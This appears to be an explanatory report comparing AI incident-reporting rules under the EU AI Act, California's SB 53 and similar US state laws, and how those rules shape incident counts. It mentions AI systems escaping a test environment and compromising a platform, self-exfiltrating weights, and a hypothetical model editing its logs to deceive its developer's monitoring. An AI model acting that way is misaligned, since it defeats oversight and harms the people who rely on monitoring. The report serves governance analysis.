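# How AI incident reporting rules differ in what must be reported and how fast, and what this does to incident counts

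## What an AI incident report is and what a reporting rule must settle

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm or could have caused it. The company that built the system, an organisation that uses it, or someone it hurt sends the report to a body that tracks such events or has the power to act on them. The practice comes from older industries, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine of them, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The case for extending it to AI is that tests before release do not catch every failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points to emergent behaviour, attacks and uses that nobody anticipated.

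Three bodies of law now require such reports. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These are systems the Act puts under special duties because of their use or because they are part of a regulated product. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises such models. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report what their laws call critical safety incidents. China relies mainly on cybersecurity rules, which apply to every network operator (anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one). Wei and Heim note that a 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI adds a duty to report illegal content.

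Incident reporting rules are scarce elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on serious incident reporting. Of these, 27 are provisions that impose or recommend some duty, and 78 are confirmed absences of any such provision. The study lists 44 provisions for the United Kingdom across its four areas of governance, and only two concern incident reporting.

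### What reports are for

People want incident reports for four reasons. Early warning lets an authority step in while harm is still spreading. Accountability means identifying the responsible company and making it fix the fault or pay for it. Learning means that other developers find out how a failure happened and avoid repeating it. Statistics should show whether AI is causing more harm than before, and where. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the reporting duty for high-risk systems, lists early warning and accountability as objectives, along with timely corrective measures and public trust through transparency.

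A rule that serves one purpose of reporting well may serve another badly. An alert is most useful in the first hours, when nobody yet knows the cause, the number of victims or whether the AI system was at fault. A statistician would prefer a record written after the investigation, under a definition that stays the same from year to year. The AI Act partly serves both purposes by letting a provider send an incomplete initial report before a complete one. Whoever counts the incidents must then decide how to treat early reports that turned out to be false alarms.

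The goals of learning and accountability conflict more. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, because an engineer who expects a fine has good reason to stay quiet. They suggest running separate systems. One model for the learning system is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, from pilots to technicians. The European Commission has offered a reassurance that is much weaker than a promise not to penalise. Its reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

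The threshold of seriousness involves a similar trade-off. The European Commission argues that without it, authorities would keep receiving reports that require no action from them. This is a fair point if the purpose of reporting is early warning. But the threshold also makes it harder to learn from incidents, because authorities never receive reports of minor failures and near misses, some of which would have shown how a later death could happen.

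Useful statistics also require an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, and an analyst can use a figure like that to correct the count. AI has no agreed method for comparing incident data over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which also raises the problem of exposure. If reports double while use of AI also doubles, the systems may be no more dangerous than before.

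### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely borrowed definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm. The harm must have actually happened. A serious AI incident is defined in the same way, except that the harm must be more severe.

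| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | injury or harm to the health of a person or group | death of a person, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | disruption of its management and operation | serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | serious violation or serious breach |
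| Property, communities, environment | harm | serious harm |

These categories are wider than they look. Health includes mental health, harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation, and use includes misuse. A company can cause an AI incident before it releases anything, for instance by breaching copyright when it trains a model. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to set the threshold for "serious".

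The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" but has not done so. It does not define near misses separately, but a clarifying note places them under hazards, as events that could have led to an incident. In ordinary safety usage, a near miss is an event that would have caused harm but for chance or a late intervention, whereas a hazard can be just a dormant software flaw. Wei and Heim, by contrast with the OECD, count near misses as incidents. So does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of alleged "harm or near harm" events run by a non-governmental group.

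Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the tool underestimates the urgency of patients whose heart medication hides a racing pulse. If the vendor discovers this flaw in testing, it is an AI hazard. Suppose instead that a woman taking this medication arrives with a severe infection, and the tool ranks her near the bottom of the list. If a nurse thinks she looks ill and moves her up, this is a near miss, which the OECD still classifies as a hazard. If no one notices and she gets sicker because she waits four hours, it is an AI incident, or a serious AI incident if she dies from the delay.

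An event can also go back to being a hazard. If a post-mortem shows that the patient would have died even with immediate care, the tool did not lead to her death, and the event is a hazard again unless the wait harmed her in some other way. A review of a year's rankings might instead find that the tool systematically places patients from one ethnic group too low. That may be a violation of rights, perhaps a serious one, even if reviewers cannot identify a patient whose health suffered. Several small delays can also count together, since the OECD wording allows for a "series of events". The same misranking can therefore fall into different categories, depending on its consequences and on what is known by the day of the report.

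The European Commission's draft guidance gives almost this case as an example of indirect causation, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. The test is whether the harm "in its concrete form" would have occurred without the malfunction, so a death that the delay brought forward by some days arguably still counts. The draft also treats a longer hospital stay as a possible form of serious harm. The case of the woman who only got sicker could therefore be a serious incident in the EU, while another country using the OECD's words might call it an ordinary one. If the tool is legally a medical device, reports under the AI Act cover only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The ethnic bias could then be reportable under the Act, while the death would fall under medical-device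 law instead.

### Reports to authorities and databases built from news

Most published figures on AI incidents come from databases that collect news stories or public submissions, not from reports required by law. The best documented of these databases is the OECD's monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Coverage that appears more than four days after the event is likely to be counted as a separate event.

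Such a database depends on what journalists found out and thought worth printing. The OECD accepts that it probably captures only a subset of events, so its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how the share of coverage shifts between themes such as child safety and cyberattacks. A mandatory report comes from a party with a legal duty to report and, usually, access to the system's logs. It is triggered by an event that meets a legal definition, and it may never leave the authority's files. In the triage case, no newspaper would hear of the nurse's correction, but the death might make the news if the family spoke to a reporter. A legal duty should bring the death to an authority either way, provided that the company under the duty learns of it.

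Wei and Heim doubt that independent databases can help people learn much from incidents, because the databases often lack the necessary detail and the industry has little stake in them. They can still serve as a check, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends that governments support them to cross-validate what companies report. A death widely covered in the press but absent from the official files would be worth asking about. Some events reach the public and the regulator together. In July 2026, models from OpenAI escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, note that OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and also informed the AI Office.

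### The choices in a reporting rule

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems along seven dimensions, including the policy goal and whether the reporter is anonymous. A finer division is more useful for comparing legal duties. Anyone drafting such a duty has to settle nine things.

1. Who reports. California and New York place their duties on model developers alone, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank. Developers do not see everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

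2. On which systems. A rule can select systems by their use, as the EU does with high-risk systems, or by the computation that went into training them, as the US states do. A small triage model falls outside a computation threshold whatever it does to patients. Start dates matter here too: the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the bulk of the EU's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out.

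3. Which events. Some rules require actual harm and others extend to hazards. California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and nobody need be hurt. The rule also has to fix the unit. If one fault misranks patients in forty hospitals, is that one incident or forty? Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems.

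4. How much harm. One death is enough under the AI Act. One branch of the US state definitions rests on catastrophic risk, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

5. What causal link to the AI. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, distinguish six, from direct cause through contributing factor to overreliance and human error. A doctor who trusts the low score without looking at the patient is a case of overreliance. A nurse who types in the wrong pulse has made a human error, which the OECD would still count, but the European Commission would leave out harm that is due to users' unexpected mistakes.

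6. What degree of knowledge. The reporter may have to establish that the AI system caused the harm, or a reasonable likelihood may be enough, as in the EU. Early warning calls for a low bar and some tolerance of false alarms.

7. From when, and within what time. Three days from the event and three days from its discovery are very different deadlines when a fault can sit unnoticed for months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a scale that runs from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign.

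8. To whom. The recipient may be a product regulator, an emergency office or a cybersecurity authority, and its powers affect how candid reporters will be. For high-risk systems the EU sends reports to the country where the incident occurred, so a fault that injures patients in three member states can generate three reports.

9. What the authority publishes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses separately whether a country has an official reporting channel and whether it has published, since 2024, any record of handling a specific incident. A country can have the channel for years without the records. Its authority may still issue warnings and penalties in that time, but outsiders have nothing to count.

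## "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act rests its reporting duties on a single definition. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- (a) a person dies, or someone's health suffers serious harm;
- (b) critical infrastructure undergoes a "serious and irreversible disruption" in its management or operation;
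- (c) someone infringes obligations in EU law that are "intended to protect fundamental rights";
- (d) property or the environment suffers serious harm.

The Act's list is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but it leaves out harm to communities and does not name labour or intellectual property rights. One of the four outcomes must already have happened, so hazards and near misses do not count, however alarming.

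The Act explains few of these words. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty for high-risk systems, required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date. It published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a list that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, wrote after the AI Omnibus, still lists the text as a draft.

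The Commission's draft has a blank where an example about medical devices should go, and a sentence on when to involve certification bodies breaks off after the word "if". Even a final text would not settle the meaning of the Act. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can do that.

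### How bad the harm must be

To define serious harm to health, the European Commission draws on its guidance on medical devices, and the threshold is fairly low. A life-threatening injury counts, but so does a temporary impairment of a body function, or surgery to prevent one. A psychological illness counts if it keeps the person from significant life activities. On this reading, if an AI safety component in a lift fails and the doors break a passenger's wrist, the provider must report a serious incident.

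The infrastructure limb, (b), is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. The Commission's examples include damage that requires rebuilding, the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. If a faulty AI system blacks out a region for two days, the disruption is serious, but limb (b) does not apply if engineers restore the supply and nothing is permanently lost. A death during the blackout would still bring the event under limb (a). The Commission wants an initial report even when a provider cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent.

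Limb (c), on fundamental rights, is the only one without the word "serious". Read literally, it would cover a hiring tool rejecting a single applicant because of her ethnicity. The Commission reads it narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

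The Commission argues that Article 73 covers only serious incidents, so some threshold must apply to this limb too. That makes sense given the purpose of the duty. But the legislators wrote "serious" into the other limbs, and the OECD's parallel definition has "serious violation", so a court could conclude that they left the word out of this one deliberately. The threshold probably affects the number of reports more than any other choice in the draft, because unlawful treatment of a single person is likely to be far more common than deaths or ruined substations.

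For property, the Commission asks whether the damage leaves the thing unusable for its intended purpose, and says the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This threshold can give odd results. Damage of €1 million to a €50 million plant is only 2%, while a ruined toy would qualify unless the authority also follows the draft's general advice to weigh scale and monetary value. The Commission also considers cultural significance, lost livelihoods and knock-on damage. These criteria suit physical objects but seem hard to apply to a drained bank account, which the OECD would treat as harm to property.

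The environmental part of limb (d) relies on two older directives, on environmental liability and environmental crime. The Commission takes from them the factors to weigh, which are the site's prior condition and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

### When a doctor follows a wrong output

In medicine, most cases depend on the word "indirectly", because the AI system rarely touches the patient and a doctor acts on its output. The European Commission treats a wrong analysis of a medical image like the wrong triage ranking, as an indirect cause of the harm that follows from the doctor's decision.

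Suppose an AI tool marks a chest scan as clear, so the doctor sends the patient home. Two days later, a blood clot in his lung puts him in intensive care. If the doctor would have treated the clot after a correct output, the tool's error indirectly caused the harm, and this is a serious incident. It would not be one if she had already decided to discharge him before she opened the tool, because the error would not have caused the harm. Nor would it be one if the tool had flagged the clot and she had overruled it, because the tool would not have malfunctioned.

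The case is harder to decide when the doctor is also at fault. The Commission's exclusion covers users' unexpected mistakes but not "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is very predictable that a tired doctor will accept the output without looking at the scan, so the exclusion should not help the provider, even if the instructions demand a second look. If she used a tool for adults on a newborn, whether the exclusion applied would depend on how foreseeable that was. The provider is the first to judge this, and it has an interest in finding the mistake unexpected.

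It is also unclear whether a single missed diagnosis is a malfunction. The Commission describes a malfunction partly as a failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated, so a tool with a documented miss rate of 5% is arguably working as described when it misses this clot. But the Commission also gives misclassifications, without qualification, as an example of incidents or malfunctions, and it does not want a strict line between the two terms. A single miss can therefore probably count, since otherwise a provider could escape the reporting duty by documenting a high error rate.

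Under the Act's *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reasonable likelihood of a causal link between the AI system and the incident is enough for a report. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough.

### Article 73: high-risk systems

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must immediately inform the provider of any serious incident it identifies, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties.

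After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The European Commission would count software updates to the component involved and changes to log files as such alterations, so a provider that wants to patch a dangerous fault on the first day would have to notify the authorities first.

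National authorities must in turn notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. This should eventually give the Commission an EU-wide list, although Article 73 does not require it to publish one.

Many incidents will not have to be reported under the AI Act because the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. Under Article 73(9), such a provider reports only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations if its system falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The Commission names three laws with equivalent duties: the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms.

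The Commission therefore concludes that providers of AI systems used in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity have to report only rights infringements under the AI Act. Its example is a system that decides where to cut power during shortages and systematically picks low-income areas. The provider would have to report that discrimination under the AI Act, but not the permanent destruction of a substation. Few disruptions of critical infrastructure would then be reportable under limb (b).

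Yet elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that a severe disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible, even when the AI provider only learns that a customer has reported it. Article 73(9) could reconcile the two passages, because its exemption depends on the provider's own duties. A grid operator that builds its own system would be exempt, but a software company that sells the system to the operator and has no equivalent duty would still have to report. The draft blurs this difference by exempting whole sectors.

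Some AI failures will appear in cybersecurity statistics and not in AI statistics. The two sets of figures will measure different things because NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive also cover events that could have caused a severe disruption but did not.

In other fields, a provider may have to report the same incident under more than one law. A faulty toy may have to be reported under both product law and the AI Act, and an incident that exposes personal data may also need a report under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Commission has promised to explain later how these laws interact. Article 73 does not cover AI components in cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves those products to their own sectoral rules.

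### Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. Open-source models are not exempt. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

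The Act does not define a serious incident for general-purpose AI models. The definition in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. The European Commission acknowledges the gap and points providers to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. One event can also trigger reporting duties under both Article 73 and Article 55. If a company builds a recruitment tool on another company's model and the tool excludes women, the toolmaker must report under Article 73, and the model's developer may have to report under Article 55.

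Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter at the Commission's request. Companies can follow it voluntarily to demonstrate compliance, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Code of Practice Explorer*, doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that choose another method must explain to the Commission why it is adequate.

Commitment 9 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers incidents, repeats the harms in Article 3(49), specifies that harm to health may be mental or physical, and adds a "serious cybersecurity breach". This includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers both accessing the weights and transferring them out of secure storage, whether by an unauthorised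 person or by the model itself.

This addition changes the kind of event that providers must report. Stealing a model's weights may not hurt anyone for months, or ever. The Code makes the breach itself a reason to report, whereas under Article 3(49) alone the developer would have to argue about whether the theft was serious harm to property. The new category also fits general-purpose models better than the older ones do, since a developer can detect an intrusion into its own servers more easily than an injury in a distant hospital.

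The legal basis for treating cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents is less secure. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, and the Act's definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. A company could therefore argue that it must report a breach only if the breach also leads to one of the four outcomes listed there. I would not expect this argument to work for a company that has signed the Code, because it would leave the Code's separate deadline for breaches with little purpose. The argument is stronger for a company that has not signed. The glossary also does not define when a breach becomes serious. Signatories commit to reporting throughout a model's life cycle, but it is less clear whether Article 55 itself covers unreleased models.

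The Code does not require providers to report a near miss on its own. But when a serious incident occurs, the provider must describe any connected patterns from its monitoring, and the Code gives data on near misses as an example. The AI Office would then learn of the earlier near misses only after a serious incident.

### What a report on a model contains

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation. Its fields follow the Code. An initial report covers:

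- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved, and the material that shows its involvement;
- what the provider has done or plans to do, and what it recommends that authorities do.

The final report adds a root cause analysis, in which the provider describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The provider also notes in the report any information it does not yet have. Much of this evidence is scattered and easily overwritten, so under the Code companies should start collecting it before any incident and keep it for at least five years.

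A provider may combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period, so there can be fewer reports than incidents. One incident can also produce an initial report, several updates and a final report. act legal would have expected the template to include a clear field identifying which of these a document is. Without one, whoever compiles the figures has to match the documents by hand.

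The Code also lists sources where providers should look for incidents they did not witness, including police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. This is sensible, but it makes databases built from news less useful for checking official files. If a provider reports an incident because of press coverage, its report and the database entry are not independent.

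This duty applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

### What is in force after the AI Omnibus

Article 55's duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models placed on the market after that date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers send incident reports to the AI Office through a secure platform called EU SEND.

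Published sources give different dates for when Article 73 starts to apply. The date is 2 August 2026 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, while Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to the two later dates. It does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 73, so the duty has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

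For now, though, providers have nothing to report under Article 73, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Section 1 of Chapter III take effect. The amended Article 111(2) supports this reading, since it exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applies, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Latvijas Banka's dates are therefore right in practice, even though the regulation never gives them as start dates for Article 73. If an AI recruitment tool discriminates against thousands of people this month, its provider does not have to report this under Article 73.

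The Omnibus also changes who receives some of the reports. A new Article 75(1a) sends reports on two kinds of high-risk systems to the AI Office instead of national authorities. These are systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, and systems that are part of, or constitute, a very large online platform or search engine. A model developer that sells its own recruitment tool will therefore report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar tool on that developer's model will report to a national authority.

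National authorities keep responsibility for some systems in the first group: those in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The new route also affects which country is informed of an incident. Under Article 73, the report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but under Article 75(1a), the AI Office forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a system from a company based in Ireland harms people in Poland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. National figures will therefore mix incidents counted by place of harm with incidents counted by place of business, unless the authorities record the two separately.

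Article 73 no longer covers AI in machinery. The Commission's 2025 draft still includes it, but the European Union has since moved it to the sectoral rules. The Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

| What the incident involves | Main recipient of the report | When the duty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models |
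| High-risk use in Annex III | Authority where the incident occurred | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| High-risk system under the AI Office's supervision | AI Office | With the rules that make the system high-risk |
| AI in lifts, toys and similar products | Authority where the incident occurred | 2 August 2028 in practice |
| AI in medical devices (rights infringements only) | Authority that the member state chooses | 2 August 2028 in practice |

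After these dates, many systems will remain outside the reporting duty. The exemption for existing systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030, but a private employer could use an unchanged recruitment tool for longer. As companies replace or redesign older products, more systems will come under Article 73. The number of reports would then rise even if AI systems caused no more harm than before.

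## "Critical safety incident" in California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws require reports of rarer and mostly more serious events than the AI Act does. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois have since copied its definition of a reportable event almost word for word.

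SB 53 calls this event a critical safety incident, and its definition has four limbs:

- (1) someone accesses, alters or takes the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- (2) a catastrophic risk materialises and harm results;
- (3) loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- (4) a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

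Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. For stolen weights and loss of control, one injury is enough, even a minor one, but property damage alone is not. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed customer data worth $900 million without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control category would not cover it. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists loss of property under this category, but the enacted text does not include it.

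SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines "critical safety incident" more broadly. It also counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage, and it covers foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) of any size. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, because protection goes to staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not change what a developer must report.

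### Catastrophic risk

Both the catastrophe limb and the deception limb depend on the term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The developer's work includes storing the model as well as developing, using or deploying it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

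- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk of harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count as damage, so a company's stock market losses after an attack do not count toward the $1 billion.

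Some very large harms fall outside this definition. Suppose a frontier model recommends drug doses for a chain of hospitals, and a calculation error seriously injures 200 patients. The number of victims is high enough, but the model has not helped to make a weapon, attacked a computer system or evaded anyone's control, and an unintentional error would not normally be assault. A criminal gang that uses a model to cut power to a region might also fall outside the definition if its members direct the attack step by step, because humans would then be supervising the model's conduct. And since the harm must come from a single incident, 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations with a chatbot would not count as a catastrophe.

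It is less clear how much harm must occur. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the risk, while the catastrophe limb refers only to harm that results when the risk materialises. Suppose a model acting without supervision attacks a city's water treatment plant in a way that could kill hundreds, but engineers shut off the supply after three people fall ill. The law could be read to mean that the risk of mass death never materialised, or that it did and the engineers limited the harm. The first reading seems more natural, since a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises when there are that many casualties, but a cautious developer might report the attack anyway.

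### The conditions for deception

The deception part of the definition covers some events that have hurt nobody. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so lying to a customer does not count. The behaviour must also occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The wording does not require the deception to succeed.

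Suppose a developer uses its own model to maintain internal software, and the model edits its activity log to hide that it has copied some passwords. The model has deceived the developer and interfered with monitoring outside of a test, but the developer still has to decide whether this increased catastrophic risk. The case for reporting is strong if the passwords open the servers that hold the model's weights. It is weaker if the model edited the log only to hide that it had skipped some routine checks, because it is hard to see how that made a catastrophe more likely.

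SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase in risk. The developer makes the first judgement in private, about an event that may embarrass it. It also has to notice the deception, which is harder if the model has interfered with the monitoring.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. A developer that sets up a fake opportunity to disable the monitoring, to see whether the model takes it, does not have to report what happens. But if a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its chemistry skills, the exception does not apply, and whether the event is reportable depends on the other conditions.

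### Four cases that California would probably not hear about

If a hacker copies the weights of a frontier model and nobody is injured, the developer does not have to report the theft. The weights may well be worth more than $1 billion, and intangible property counts, but the catastrophe part of the definition requires the model to do something on the list, and here a person stole the weights. If the hacker later uses the copy to disable a hospital's computers and a patient is injured, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The developer may never learn this, because it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a serious theft of weights is reportable in itself.

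In another case, a man kills himself after a chatbot built on a frontier model has encouraged him for weeks. One death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, so the developer would have to report it only if it counted as a loss of control. SB 53 does not define that term, but it suggests a model that people can no longer direct or stop, not a chatbot that gives harmful replies through its normal service. The family might argue that the developer lost control when the model ignored its safety training, but that reading would cover almost any harmful reply, which seems too broad for a law about catastrophes. The death is probably not reportable under SB 53, although the AI Act's definition includes a single death that an AI system indirectly caused.

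In the third and clearest case, a hiring tool rejects thousands of qualified women because of their sex. No part of the definition covers discrimination, however many people it affects. The company that sells the tool probably has no duty to report under SB 53 anyway, because it is unlikely to have trained a frontier model itself.

Finally, suppose police arrest a man who has used a frontier model to plan the release of a pathogen. The model gave him expert-level help, and hundreds of people could have died, so there was a catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to report this near miss, because the plan caused no harm and the man, not the model, deceived the developer. If he had released the pathogen and made 60 people seriously ill, the developer would have to report it, unless he could have found much the same information elsewhere.

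SB 53's emergency rule leaves this gap open. It requires a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer discovers the plot while the man is still free, this rule does not require it to call the police, although it has every reason to and another law may require it.

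### From the developer to Cal OES

The duty to report applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Revenue matters only for enforcement. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller ones. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, estimates that only a few companies and models currently meet the thresholds, though the number could rise quickly by 2030.

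Developers must report incidents involving their own frontier models within 15 days of discovery. California encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving smaller models.

Reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its reporting mechanism must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer could provide all this in a few sentences. It may amend the report later but does not have to, and California has no equivalent of the root cause analysis in the EU's template, so Cal OES may learn of an incident without learning how it happened.

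Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially, through the same portal that developers use on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The family in the suicide case could file a report, but this would not make the death a critical safety incident.

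The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain these reports. The California Legislature's stated reason for the exemption is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

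Cal OES also receives some information about hazards. Large frontier developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. In a summary, a developer might describe how a model could get around its oversight, even if no critical safety incident has occurred. The summaries are also confidential and are separate from the incident reports.

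### The annual summary and the federal alternative

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. KPMG describes the report as public, although SB 53 only requires Cal OES to send it to the legislature and the governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few developers, even a short description of an incident might identify the company, so Cal OES may report little more than the number of incidents.

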